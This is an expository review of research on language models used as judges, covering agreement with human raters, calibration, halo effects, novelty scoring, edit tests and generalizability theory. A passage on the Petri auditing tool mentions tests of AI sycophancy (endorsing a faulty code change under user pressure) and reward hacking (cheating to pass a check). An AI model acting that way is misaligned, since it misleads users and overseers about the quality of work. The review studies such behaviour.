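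Suppose a chatbot gives ordinary replies in the control conversations and refuses openly when the user presses it. If a judge gives both kinds of reply a 0, its scores show no effect of pressure, but if it gives the ordinary replies a 1 and the refusals a 0, its scores show the chatbot becoming less encouraging under pressure. A rule that gives routine sympathy a 1 was meant for only a few of the seven signs, and Singh and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.2 applied it to all of them.

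### How pooling raises agreement

Across all 800 *CoMPASS* conversations, the two judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80. When calculated separately for each chatbot, the correlation averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.82. The pooled correlation is higher largely because some chatbots are much more encouraging than others, and both judges' scores reflect that difference. The tests of pressure compare conversations with the same chatbot, so the lower figure is the relevant one for them.

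Pooling tasks with different mean scores also raises the ICC. Suppose the items in one task have a variance of 0.2, and a rater's error has a variance of 0.3. The ICC is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.40. Adding an equal number of items from a second task, with the same two variances but a mean score three points higher, raises the variance between items by 2.25, to 2.45. The ICC becomes 2.45 / (2.45 + 0.3), or 0.89, even though the raters are no better at telling apart two items from the same task.

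Li and colleagues compared three grading scales. The table shows their results for the 0-to-5 scale by benchmark, giving the reliability of the mean score of twelve people and of six judge models.

| Benchmark | People | Judge models |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.978 | 0.969 |
| ToxiGen (toxic text) | 0.953 | 0.963 |
| MoralChoice (moral dilemmas) | 0.949 | 0.957 |
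| TruthfulQA (true or false answers) | 0.881 | 0.820 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended answers) | 0.899 | 0.632 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.930 | 0.573 |

When all the items are pooled, the judge models look almost as reliable as the people, but on summaries and open-ended answers they are far less reliable. Only a little of that gap comes from comparing twelve people with six judge models. On summaries, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a single-rater reliability of about 0.53 for a person and 0.18 for a judge model. Newer judge models may agree more closely than these older ones, but a figure pooled across all items would not show whether they do.

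Similar scores for all the items can also lower the correlation between judges that agree closely. In *CoMPASS*, the two judges' scores were closer together for Claude Haiku than for any other chatbot, but their rank correlation was the second lowest because Claude Haiku's scores varied so little.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, give the same explanation for a more extreme case. They used Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations to provoke bad behavior in another. Three judge models scored each record from 1 to 10 for the behavior and for how realistic the situation was. In tests of sycophancy (here, endorsing a faulty code change under pressure from the user), Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for the behavior and −0.04 for realism, which means the judges disagreed about realism slightly more than they would by chance.

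Slater and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of the realism scores, which averaged between 8.1 and 8.8 in every experimental condition of the sycophancy tests. The narrow range can't fully explain it, because in tests of reward hacking (cheating to pass a check) the averages ranged from 6.3 to 8.6 and alpha was still only 0.15. Two of the judges ranked those records fairly similarly (a correlation of 0.68), but the third agreed with neither. No people scored the records, so the high alpha for sycophancy shows only that the judges applied a similar standard.

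### Calibrating a judge with human scores

If a judge is too strict by a steady amount, an evaluator can measure the gap on a few human-scored texts and correct for it. Sunkavalli tried this on the ENEM essays in an exploratory analysis added after registration. The table gives the root-mean-square error on essays not used for the correction, averaged over the judges.

| Correction | Human-scored essays | Typical error |
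|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average gap | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average gap | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the average gap | 100 | 160 |
| Match the mean and the spread | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays provide most of the benefit. Matching the whole distribution of scores does worse than the simpler corrections because it also reproduces random variation in a small sample. The difference between 160 and 154 is too small to be reliable.

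Subtracting the average gap between judge and human scores removes only about 30% of the squared error. The rest comes from disagreements about particular essays. The published figures imply that the human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would produce a typical error of about 180 points. The judges did worse than that before the correction and only slightly better after it. Some of the remaining error must come from the human scores, but measuring how much would require a second human rating.

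The correction matters most when a score decides something. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. Calibration on 100 essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed despite failing on their human scores, so about a quarter of the essays still got a different result from the one their human scores gave.

A single correction also assumes that the judge is equally strict with good and bad texts. On the ENEM essays, the judges scored the fifth with the lowest human scores 62 points above the human rater, and the fifth with the highest 216 points below. Errors in the human scores could explain much of this pattern, because the top fifth includes some essays that the human rater overrated, and any second rater would tend to score those lower. Sunkavalli checked by grouping the English essays by one rater's scores and comparing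 the judges with the other rater. The pattern remained on two of the four sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the last, so evaluators need to check for it on their own texts.

### Narrow criteria and broad qualities

Judge models agree with people most closely when the rubric covers something a reader can point to. In *Agent-ValueBench*, three psychologists applied the same rubrics as the judge to 100 records, without knowing its scores. The judge matched the human score exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 narrow questions. When they differed, the judge most often gave a 2 (full success) where people gave a 1 (partial success).

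Two other benchmarks for AI agents report similar figures. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which covers office work in healthcare, the judge decides whether an agent completed each part of a task. It agreed with human reviewers 93.3% of the time, as often as the reviewers agreed with one another. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a user's phone, the judge agreed with people on 95.7% of criteria and with a second judge model on 95.9%.

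Percentages like these can be high by chance if nearly every answer is a pass, but chance doesn't explain the agreement in either paper. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.89 in *iPrefBench*. *HealthAdminBench* used 30 parts that the judge had passed and 30 that it had failed, so agreement by chance would be 50%, and 93.3% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.87.

Judges agree less with people on open-ended scores. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, compared a judge's open-ended scores with those of two of the paper's authors on 48 samples. The two authors were within 0.25 of each other on 97.9% of samples, while the judge was within 0.25 of their average on only 68.8%. The authors evidently shared a standard that the judge didn't apply in the same way, even though all three had the same rubric and evidence.

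Judge models can agree with people much less on broad traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had people and judge models rate 300 samples of text for traits of character. The correlation between the mean human score and the mean judge score was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. Both correlations may be higher than they would be for typical text, because the researchers chose samples that covered a wide range of scores. Averaging the ratings for each of the 25 models raised the correlation for guardedness to 0.78. Judges that are unreliable on single texts can therefore be useful for comparing systems, as long as their errors differ from one text to the next.

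These benchmarks use different judges, raters and texts as well as different rubrics, so the comparison is rough. A better test would have the same judges and people rate the same texts on both kinds of criteria.

### When judges agree with each other more than with people

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had five judge models and three people rate 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and daily life in eight Indian languages. The ratings covered three criteria. Task quality measured whether the answer met requirements that a rater could verify. Mukherjee and colleagues class the other two, linguistic acceptability and hallucination, as subjective, although invented facts can in principle be checked.

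| Average correlation | Task quality | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two judges | 0.530 | 0.356 | 0.349 |
| Between two people | 0.474 | 0.357 | 0.364 |
| Between a judge and a person | 0.418 | 0.207 | 0.239 |
| Judge–person as a share of person–person | 88% | 58% | 66% |

On the two subjective criteria, judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but a judge and a person agreed much less than two people did. The judges' agreement must therefore partly reflect preferences that people don't share. An evaluator who looked only at the judges' scores couldn't detect this, and would have no reason to trust the judges less than a human panel.

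The three correlations show how far apart the two standards are. If each rater's individual errors are independent, the correlation between the standard that the judges share and the standard that the people share is

$$\frac{r_{\text{judge–person}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{judge–judge}}\times r_{\text{person–person}}}}$$

This gives correlations of 0.83 for task quality, 0.67 for hallucination and 0.58 for linguistic acceptability. Averaging over more judges removes their individual errors and brings the result closer to the judges' shared standard, but it can't bring that standard closer to people's. Even the average of an unlimited number of similar judges would have a correlation of only 0.58 with people's shared view of linguistic acceptability.

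The gap was wider on a second benchmark, where judges and people chose the better of two answers to medical questions. Kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. Training three of the models on human ratings made them use more of the scale but barely improved their agreement with people.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that validation studies can make judges look better than they are by comparing them with the average of several people's ratings, which contains less noise than one person's ratings and is easier to match. On task quality, a judge's correlation was 0.418 with one person and 0.519 with the average of three people. The second figure is higher than the 0.474 between two people, but that doesn't show that the judge outperforms a human rater. A fair comparison holds one person back and measures both that person and the judge against the average of the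 other two. On that test, the judges came close to the held-out person on task quality and fell well short on the other two criteria.

Cong and colleagues found a similar contrast when they analyzed summary ratings with a Rasch model. The 17 judge models were more reliable than the people, but the two groups' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of only 0.37. Part of the gap came from the choice of raters. Many of the models were very small, and five of the eight people were crowd workers. When Cong and colleagues kept only the seven largest models and the three experts, the correlation rose to 0.69.

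Judge models and people also had trouble with different things. Cong and colleagues called a rating task hard for a group if the group's ratings were further than usual from the model's predictions. Checking whether a summary was consistent with its article was hard for the judge models in 75% of cases and for people in 51%. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. Disagreement among judge models is therefore a poor guide to which texts people need to check.

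### A more favorable verdict

Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that judge models are broadly trustworthy. Averaged over all their judge designs for sentiment and toxicity, the mean score was 0.11 points from the human mean on a 1-to-7 scale, and 7% of designs were off by more than 0.3. On toxicity, the judges' average gap from people was 0.16 points, compared with 0.82 and 1.03 for two widely used automatic classifiers. In a second task, judges decided whether answers to difficult exam questions were right, and 96.5% of their verdicts were correct.

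A gap of 0.11 points is about 2% of a 1-to-7 scale, while the average gap in Sunkavalli's audit was 93 points, or 9% of the ENEM scale. Several differences between the studies could explain why the audit found a larger gap.

These tasks were easier to judge than essays. Most readers can usually tell whether a sentence is positive or negative, but a judge scoring an essay has to weigh several qualities and decide how much each flaw should lower the score. In the exam task, the judge also saw the correct answer, so it could compare the two answers instead of working out the right one itself. Within the study, judges were less accurate on toxicity, where people disagreed more, than on sentiment.

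The models were also newer, and all were reasoning models. Sunkavalli limited each reply to 100 tokens, so the judge could not explain its reasoning before giving a score. Reasoning may have helped, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reducing it from medium to low made no difference in the exam task.

The 96.5% figure warrants some caution because the judges helped decide which verdicts counted as correct. For 553 of the 600 answers, at least 90% of the judge designs agreed, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. They settled only the other 47 by hand. An error shared by nearly all the judges would therefore have counted as correct. Such errors are probably rare when the judge can see the right answer, but this method would miss the kind of shared bias that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

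Highly accurate judges can also err in opposite directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. Switching to another model changed this share by up to 56 percentage points, and a detailed prompt lowered it by 29 points. Suppose two judges each make 21 errors on 600 answers (96.5% accuracy). If the first wrongly accepts 17 answers and wrongly rejects 4, while the second wrongly accepts 5 and wrongly rejects 16, the same system scores 4 percentage points higher with the first judge.

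## Do judge models measure each dimension separately?

A profile holds more information than a mean only if its scores measure different things. If a judge gives a proposal a 4 for both novelty and feasibility because the writing is polished, both scores measure the writing. Scores have discriminant validity if the score for each quality is distinct from the scores for other qualities. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) questions whether judge models' scores have it, because the models often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance.

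### How studies estimate halo

A high correlation between two dimensions doesn't prove halo, because well-argued essays often really are better organised. Suppose a judge's scores on any two dimensions have two things in common: the essay's overall quality, with variance $V_q$, and the judge's own general impression of that essay, with variance $V_h$. Whatever affects only one dimension has variance $V_e$. The raw correlation between the dimensions is

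$$r_{\text{raw}}=\frac{V_q+V_h}{V_q+V_h+V_e}$$

To isolate halo, researchers remove the effects of quality and severity with a model such as the many-facet Rasch model. They subtract its predictions from the actual scores and correlate the remainders, called residuals:

$$r_{\text{residual}}=\frac{V_h}{V_h+V_e}$$

If the three variances are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the raw correlation is 0.60 and the residual correlation is 0.20. If they are 0.6, 0 and 0.4, the raw correlation is still 0.60, but the residual correlation is 0 because there is no halo.

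The method has two weaknesses. Because it models each essay with a single quality value, real links between particular dimensions, such as grammar and vocabulary, remain in the residuals. It also counts an overall opinion as halo whenever other raters don't share it, even if the opinion is well founded.

### Judge models and trained raters

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit compared halo, the tendency for a rating on one dimension to influence the others, in judge models and trained human raters. On the Portuguese essays, the raw correlations between dimensions ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the twelve judges. The residual correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, with an average of 0.26.

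For the human baseline, Sunkavalli used trained raters' scores on two sets of English essays. The raters' residual correlations were between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and about 0.26 on the other, averaging 0.148. The judges' residual correlations therefore seemed to match or exceed those of the trained raters. They exceeded the human average by 0.116, only just above the margin of 0.10 that he had fixed in advance.

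That comparison used different essays, languages and criteria for the judges and the people. Sunkavalli then had eleven judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the trained raters, which took 7,700 more calls, and fitted one model to everyone's scores on each set. The result reversed:

| Residual correlation | Set 7 | Set 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained raters, modelled alone | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.26 |
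| Two trained raters, modelled with the judges | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |
| Eleven judges, median | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Eleven judges, range | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.58 |

On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the human rater who showed the most. But the human halo estimates rose sharply when the judges were added to the statistical model, even though the human scores hadn't changed. This is probably because a model fitted to only two raters estimates an essay's quality from those raters' own scores, so much of their general impression becomes part of the quality estimate and is missing from the residuals. With eleven judges added, the quality estimate mostly follows the judges' consensus, and any opinion of an essay that the people hold and the judges don't is counted as human halo.

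The first comparison probably favored the people, and the second probably favored the judges. Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved. He also acknowledges that he ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result, and might not have run it if the judges had shown less halo in the first.

Evidence that separate calls reduce halo comes from an exploratory test that doesn't depend on a human baseline. Six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 Portuguese essays, with one call for each of the five dimensions (3,750 calls in total). The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six judges. Some of the drop may come from random variation, which is independent across separate calls, and the test doesn't show that the separate scores are more accurate.

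### Do criterion scores explain the overall verdict?

When a judge scores several criteria and then gives an overall verdict, evaluators can check whether the criterion scores predict the verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues did this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. The judge compares each system's answer with a baseline model's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gives an overall verdict. Each judgment has five levels, from one answer being much better to the other being much better. The prompt forbids the judge from using other criteria or letting one criterion influence another.

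Feuer and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the overall verdict $o_i$ from the five criterion scores $f_{ij}$:

$$o_i=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij}+\varepsilon_i$$

They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. The table shows how much of the variance in verdicts neither version explained.

| Judge | Unexplained variance |
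|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't apply the rubric they receive, but the prompt also tells the judge to weight the criteria differently for each task. A judge might reasonably let correctness decide a mathematics question and style decide a poem, and a regression with fixed weights would count that as unexplained variance. Missing data also matter. In DeepSeek's runs without reasoning, the researchers couldn't extract 13% to 17% of the criterion scores on average, so they recorded those as "no preference". All four judges are also well behind current models.

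Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. These raw correlations partly reflect real differences in quality, because the systems ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a system as weak as OPT-125M will do worse on almost every criterion. Scoring the five criteria separately therefore added little information about these systems, but the correlations don't show how much of the overlap came from a halo effect.

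Scoring some criteria in separate runs changed the scores considerably but left the ranking of the systems mostly unchanged. This is compatible with Sunkavalli's result because separate calls can weaken the link between two scores for the same text without changing which system is better on average.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found a similar problem when comparing whole benchmarks across 53 models. Whether two benchmarks were both scored by judge models was a better predictor of how similar their results were than whether they were supposed to measure the same concept. The finding held when the researchers changed the judge on four benchmarks. But most of the judge-scored benchmarks concern safety, so their shared subject may account for some of the similarity.

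### Novelty scores on a five-point rubric

A score can be distinct from the others and still fail to measure the quality it is named for. Novelty is a hard case because even human experts often disagree about it.

Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built RINoBench from papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2022 and 2023, whose reviewers had scored technical and empirical novelty. They kept papers whose novelty scores differed by no more than one point, averaged the scores and sorted the averages into five categories. A language model then condensed each paper into a problem, an objective and an approach. The final set has 1,381 ideas, 277 of them for testing.

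Seven models, including GPT-5 and o3, scored each idea's novelty from 1 to 5 after receiving the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers on average. The definitions of a 3 and a 4 are almost the same as those in Yu and Qiu's rubric for research proposals.

No model correctly identified any of the 15 test ideas in the lowest category, "not novel". Five of the seven, including GPT-5, also failed to identify any of the 34 ideas in the highest category. The models mostly answered 3 or 4.

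Schopf and Färber mainly use F1, which combines the share of a category's ideas that a model finds with the share of its answers in that category that are right. GPT-5 had the highest average F1 over the five categories, at 17.2 out of 100. Picking scores at random would give about 18.5, based on the published category sizes. The models' average errors ranged from 0.93 to 1.04 points, while answering 3 every time would give an average error of 0.86.

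The models' explanations looked much better than their scores. They covered most of the reviewers' arguments about what was new and what earlier work had already done, and they rarely invented facts. An evaluator who read only the explanations would probably trust the scores too much.

The test puts the models at a disadvantage because they saw only a summary of each idea. Reviewers read the full papers, including the experiments, and half of the target score concerns empirical novelty. Still, a judge that gives nearly every idea a 3 or a 4 provides little information about novelty, and its novelty scores will have little influence on a composite.

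### Experts and judges with opposite preferences

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested novelty judgments on research questions, which don't require a judge to assess a method or its results. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions that language models reconstructed from 746 recent computer science papers. Six models read the earlier work that each paper built on, and each wrote five alternative questions.

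Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored each question from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well it addressed a gap in the literature. When the judges scored each question alone, both rated the best of GPT-5.5's five questions as less obvious than the authors' question in 27.2% of cases. When the judges saw the questions together, the figure rose to 49.1%.

Two experts then compared 50 of these pairs for non-obviousness without knowing who had written which question.

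| Rater | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

Choosing the best of five questions gives GPT-5.5 an advantage, especially with the judges if their scores decided which was best. That advantage can't explain why both experts preferred the authors' questions. However, the experts gave the same verdict on only 60% of individual pairs, and their overall preferences would produce about 49% agreement by chance.

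The experts described many of the generated questions as narrow and too closely tied to one earlier paper. When Sinhahajari and colleagues tested the judges on this directly, the judges rated the authors' question as less tied to its sources in 82% and 90% of the pairs. The judges could therefore detect narrowness, but it didn't lower their scores for non-obviousness.

Narrowness barely predicts which question an expert chose in a particular pair. Sinhahajari and colleagues argue that it strongly affects the experts' view of novelty, because Expert 1's choices matched the judges' narrowness ratings in 72% and 76% of the pairs. But chance would produce about 66% and 71%, since Expert 1 and the judges both favored the authors' questions most of the time. Expert 2's agreement was slightly below chance. Narrowness may still help explain why the experts generally preferred the authors' questions.

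A second experiment suggests that the judges may even give narrower questions higher scores. When the researchers removed some restrictions from the prompt that Gemini used to write questions, the narrowness of its best questions fell from 1.00 to 0.47 on a 0-to-3 scale, matching the authors' questions. Gemini's scores as a judge also fell, from 2.39 to 1.90 for originality and from 1.81 to 1.46 for non-obviousness. This doesn't prove that the judge mistook narrowness for originality, because the new questions may really have been less original. The experts still preferred the authors' questions in 62% and 56% of 50 new pairs.

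### Small changes to the prompt

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested whether novelty judgments stay the same after changes that an evaluator might consider minor. They took ideas from papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The high-novelty group contains accepted papers with top ratings whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed. The low-novelty group contains rejected papers with the opposite reviews. A second low-novelty group contains ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in one attempt without access to the literature.

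Three GPT-5 models and three Claude models acted as judges, either deciding whether a single idea was novel or choosing the more novel of two. For each pair, the researchers called the judge three times with the ideas in each order and took the majority verdict.

One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. Another left this out and only asked which idea was novel. On pairs with generated ideas, replacing the first prompt with the second lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50%, and changed 55.8% of its verdicts. Ties counted as errors, so accuracy below 50% doesn't necessarily mean the judge did worse than guessing. But the share of changed verdicts doesn't depend on whether the labels are right, and two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be correct.

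A judge's stability on one kind of text didn't carry over to another. With pairs of human ideas, GPT-5.4 dropped only about 7 points after the same switch, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped about 21. An evaluator who tested both judges on published papers would have chosen GPT-5.4 as the steadier one, even though it was less steady on generated ideas.

The usual remedies helped little. Reducing the reasoning effort lowered accuracy by at most 7 points, and some judges improved. Giving judges related papers raised accuracy by at most 16 points, and for some judges not at all. One judge correctly labeled a combination of two concepts novel, but when given separate papers on each concept, it rejected the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients".

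These results are less discouraging than RINoBench's in one respect. With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an F1 of 80.5 when classifying single human ideas and 88.9 when the low-novelty ideas were generated. The task was easier than RINoBench's because it had only two categories and the ideas came from opposite extremes. The study didn't use numbered scales, so it doesn't show how far a prompt change would move a 1-to-5 score.

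Changing the prompt can also affect comparisons between systems. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family, a new prompt changed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. It shifted the stronger model's win rate by up to 29 percentage points.

### Judged novelty and later impact

Another way to check a judge is to see which ideas resemble later successful research. *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to write 200 research ideas, half with access to papers from before June 2023 and half without, and compared them with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea matched a paper if a model trained on scientific text gave the two a similarity of at least 0.96. Each paper's impact score was weighted 60% on citations and 40% on whether it appeared at a leading conference. An idea received the highest impact score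 among its matches, or 0 if it had none.

The ideas written with access to papers averaged 0.297 on this measure, compared with 0.119 for those written without access. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups almost the same overall score, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. It rated the ideas written without access higher for novelty, 7.11 to 6.68.

Jiang also correlated the judge's scores with the impact scores within each group:

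| Judge's score | Ideas written with papers | Ideas written without papers |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.291 | −0.140 |
| Feasibility | 0.252 | 0.006 |
| Expected impact | −0.225 | −0.150 |
| Overall | −0.075 | −0.124 |

Only the first three correlations in the middle column are statistically significant. Jiang concludes that the judge gives higher scores to ideas that sound novel than to those that anticipate real research.

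The negative correlation with novelty is weak evidence against the judge, because the impact measure gives higher scores to ideas that resemble papers other people wrote. An original idea that nobody pursued gets a 0, just like a bad one, so even an accurate novelty score could correlate negatively with impact. The result for expected impact is more worrying because that score is supposed to predict success, although the same matching method affects it. The model that wrote the ideas also had training data up to December 2023, six months past the cut-off, so some of the papers its ideas appeared to predict may have been in that data.

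### Testing a judge with edits

These studies all need an outside standard, such as reviewers' scores or later citations, and each standard has flaws. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proposes a test based on edits to the text. A valid judge must change its score when, and only when, an edit changes the quality being scored.

For a research proposal, an evaluator could write down the expected changes before running the judge:

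| Edit | Novelty | Feasibility | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the new method with a standard one | Lower | Same or higher | Same |
| Require data that nobody can collect | Same | Lower | Same |
| Put the steps in a confusing order | Same | Same | Lower |
| Reword every sentence without changing its meaning | Same | Same | Same |

If all three scores fall after the steps are scrambled, clarity is affecting the judge's scores on the other dimensions. A correlation between dimensions could arise because clear proposals tend to be better in other ways, but this result can't, because the two versions differ only in the edit. If the novelty score stays the same when a standard method replaces the new one, the judge isn't measuring novelty, however consistent its scores are.

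The weighted-sum reward for medical answers fails this kind of test, because deleting an answer's most important advice changed the reward no more than a harmless paraphrase did.

Evaluators can also change what the judge compares the text with, while keeping the text the same. Sternlicht and colleagues describe a test by Miri Liu and ChengXiang Zhai that adds the paper being scored to the pool of earlier work. A valid novelty score should then fall.

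In an edit test, a person still has to confirm that each edit changes only the intended quality. This can be difficult for research ideas, since replacing an untested method with a standard one makes a proposal less novel but may also make it easier to carry out. The evaluator also needs to score the unedited text several times, because its scores can vary between calls.

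## How large must a difference in scores be to count?

Suppose one system averages 3.9 and another 3.6. Different items, another judge or a second run would have produced somewhat different means, so an evaluator needs to know how much the gap could change by chance. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest gap between two systems' mean scores that an evaluator can distinguish from measurement error. Evaluators can calculate it with generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing that estimates how much error comes from each source.

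### Splitting the variance

*Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's two stages for measurements of the brain and body. In a generalizability study, researchers collect scores under varied conditions and estimate how much variance comes from each source. In a decision study, they use those estimates to predict how precise other designs would be. Researchers can't estimate the contribution of a condition that never varies, called a hidden facet, such as the judge in a study with only one.

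When every system answers the same tasks, item $i$ is each system's text for task $i$. The score that system $s$ gets for item $i$ from judge $j$ on run $r$ is then a sum of effects:

$$x_{sijr}=\mu+a_s+a_i+a_j+a_{si}+a_{sj}+a_{ij}+a_{sij}+e_{sijr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean. Each of the other terms has its own variance:

| Variance | Source | Error when comparing two systems? |
|---|---|---|
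| $V_s$ | Real differences between systems | No, this is the signal |
| $V_i$ | Some tasks lead to higher scores | No |
| $V_j$ | Judges differ in severity | No |
| $V_{ij}$ | Judges differ in severity on particular tasks | No |
| $V_{si}$ | Some systems do better on particular tasks | Yes |
| $V_{sj}$ | Some judges favor particular systems | Yes |
| $V_{sij}$ | Some judges favor a system on particular tasks | Yes |
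| $V_e$ | Scores change between repeated calls | Yes |

Task difficulty and severity cancel out as long as both systems face the same tasks and the same versions of the same judges.

With $n_i$ items, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ runs, the error variance of a system's mean is

$$E=\frac{V_{si}}{n_i}+\frac{V_{sj}}{n_j}+\frac{V_{sij}}{n_in_j}+\frac{V_e}{n_in_jn_r}$$

The gap between two systems has twice this variance, so at the 95% level the minimum detectable difference (MDD) is

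$$\mathrm{MDD}=1.96\sqrt{2E}$$

A true difference of exactly this size would reach significance only about half the time. It would have to be about 1.4 times as large to reach significance 80% of the time.

Suppose $V_{si}$ is 0.30, $V_{sj}$ is 0.04, $V_{sij}$ is 0.27 and $V_e$ is 0.12.

| Items | Judges | Runs | Calls per system | MDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 1 | 5 | 150 | 0.68 |
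| 300 | 1 | 1 | 300 | 0.57 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | Unlimited | 0.55 |
| 30 | 2 | 1 | 60 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 120 | 0.42 |

With unlimited items and one judge, every term in $E$ vanishes except $V_{sj}$, so the MDD is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.04), or 0.55 points. Adding items can't lower it further, because a judge that favors a system's style does so on every item. A second judge with different preferences halves the $V_{sj}$ term. In this example, two judges and 30 items therefore give a smaller MDD than one judge and any number of items.

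### When a judge's bias counts as error

Evaluators who ignore the choice of judge become more confident as they add items, but not more accurate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) demonstrated this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Three judge models scored the answers using five versions of the prompt. Messing calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt at a time, then checked how often they contained the average over all the judges and prompts. They did so reasonably often with 100 matches but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the intervals narrowed around one judge and prompt's result.

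Whether $V_{sj}$ is error depends on what the evaluator claims. If the claim is only that a particular judge model scores system A above system B, that judge's bias is part of the result, and the evaluator can establish even a tiny gap with enough items. The floor applies to the broader claim that A is better by the standards of capable judges in general. Messing notes that intervals built for the broader claim are too wide when the evaluator cares only about a fixed panel of judges.

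An evaluator with a single judge can't estimate the floor. Zhu (2026) argues in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that a high reliability coefficient doesn't help either. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against ten-point checklists, a standard measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts on the same answers. In simulations that held the judge's error rate constant, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. The coefficient therefore depends heavily on the texts and can't show how accurate the judge is.

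### Measured floors and published improvements

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated the variances from 350,000 judgments. Anand paired fourteen models with three prompts each to make 42 systems, and nine judges scored the systems' answers three times on a 0-to-5 scale. The tasks came from three public benchmarks and a fourth set, which Anand had screened for tasks that separate systems well. The fourth set used slightly different systems.

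Anand also calculated a generalizability coefficient, $V_s/(V_s+E)$, which is the share of variance in the systems' means that reflects real differences. With one judge, it can't exceed $V_s/(V_s+V_{sj})$ (the ceiling in the table), even with unlimited items. The last two columns give the number of judges needed to reach a coefficient of 0.8, a conventional target, with 30 items and three runs.

| Tasks | MDD, 30 items, one judge | Ceiling, nine-judge panel | Ceiling, six-judge panel | Judges needed, nine-judge panel | Judges needed, six-judge panel |
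|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Screened set | 1.24 | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The six-judge panel leaves out a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge, served by a different provider. Anand thinks the six current models are a better guide to practice. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the paper states which judges it covers.

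The ceiling also depends on which systems are compared. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between systems made up 2.8% of the variance in MT-Bench scores. For neighbouring systems in the top ten, a single judge would get the order wrong 45% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

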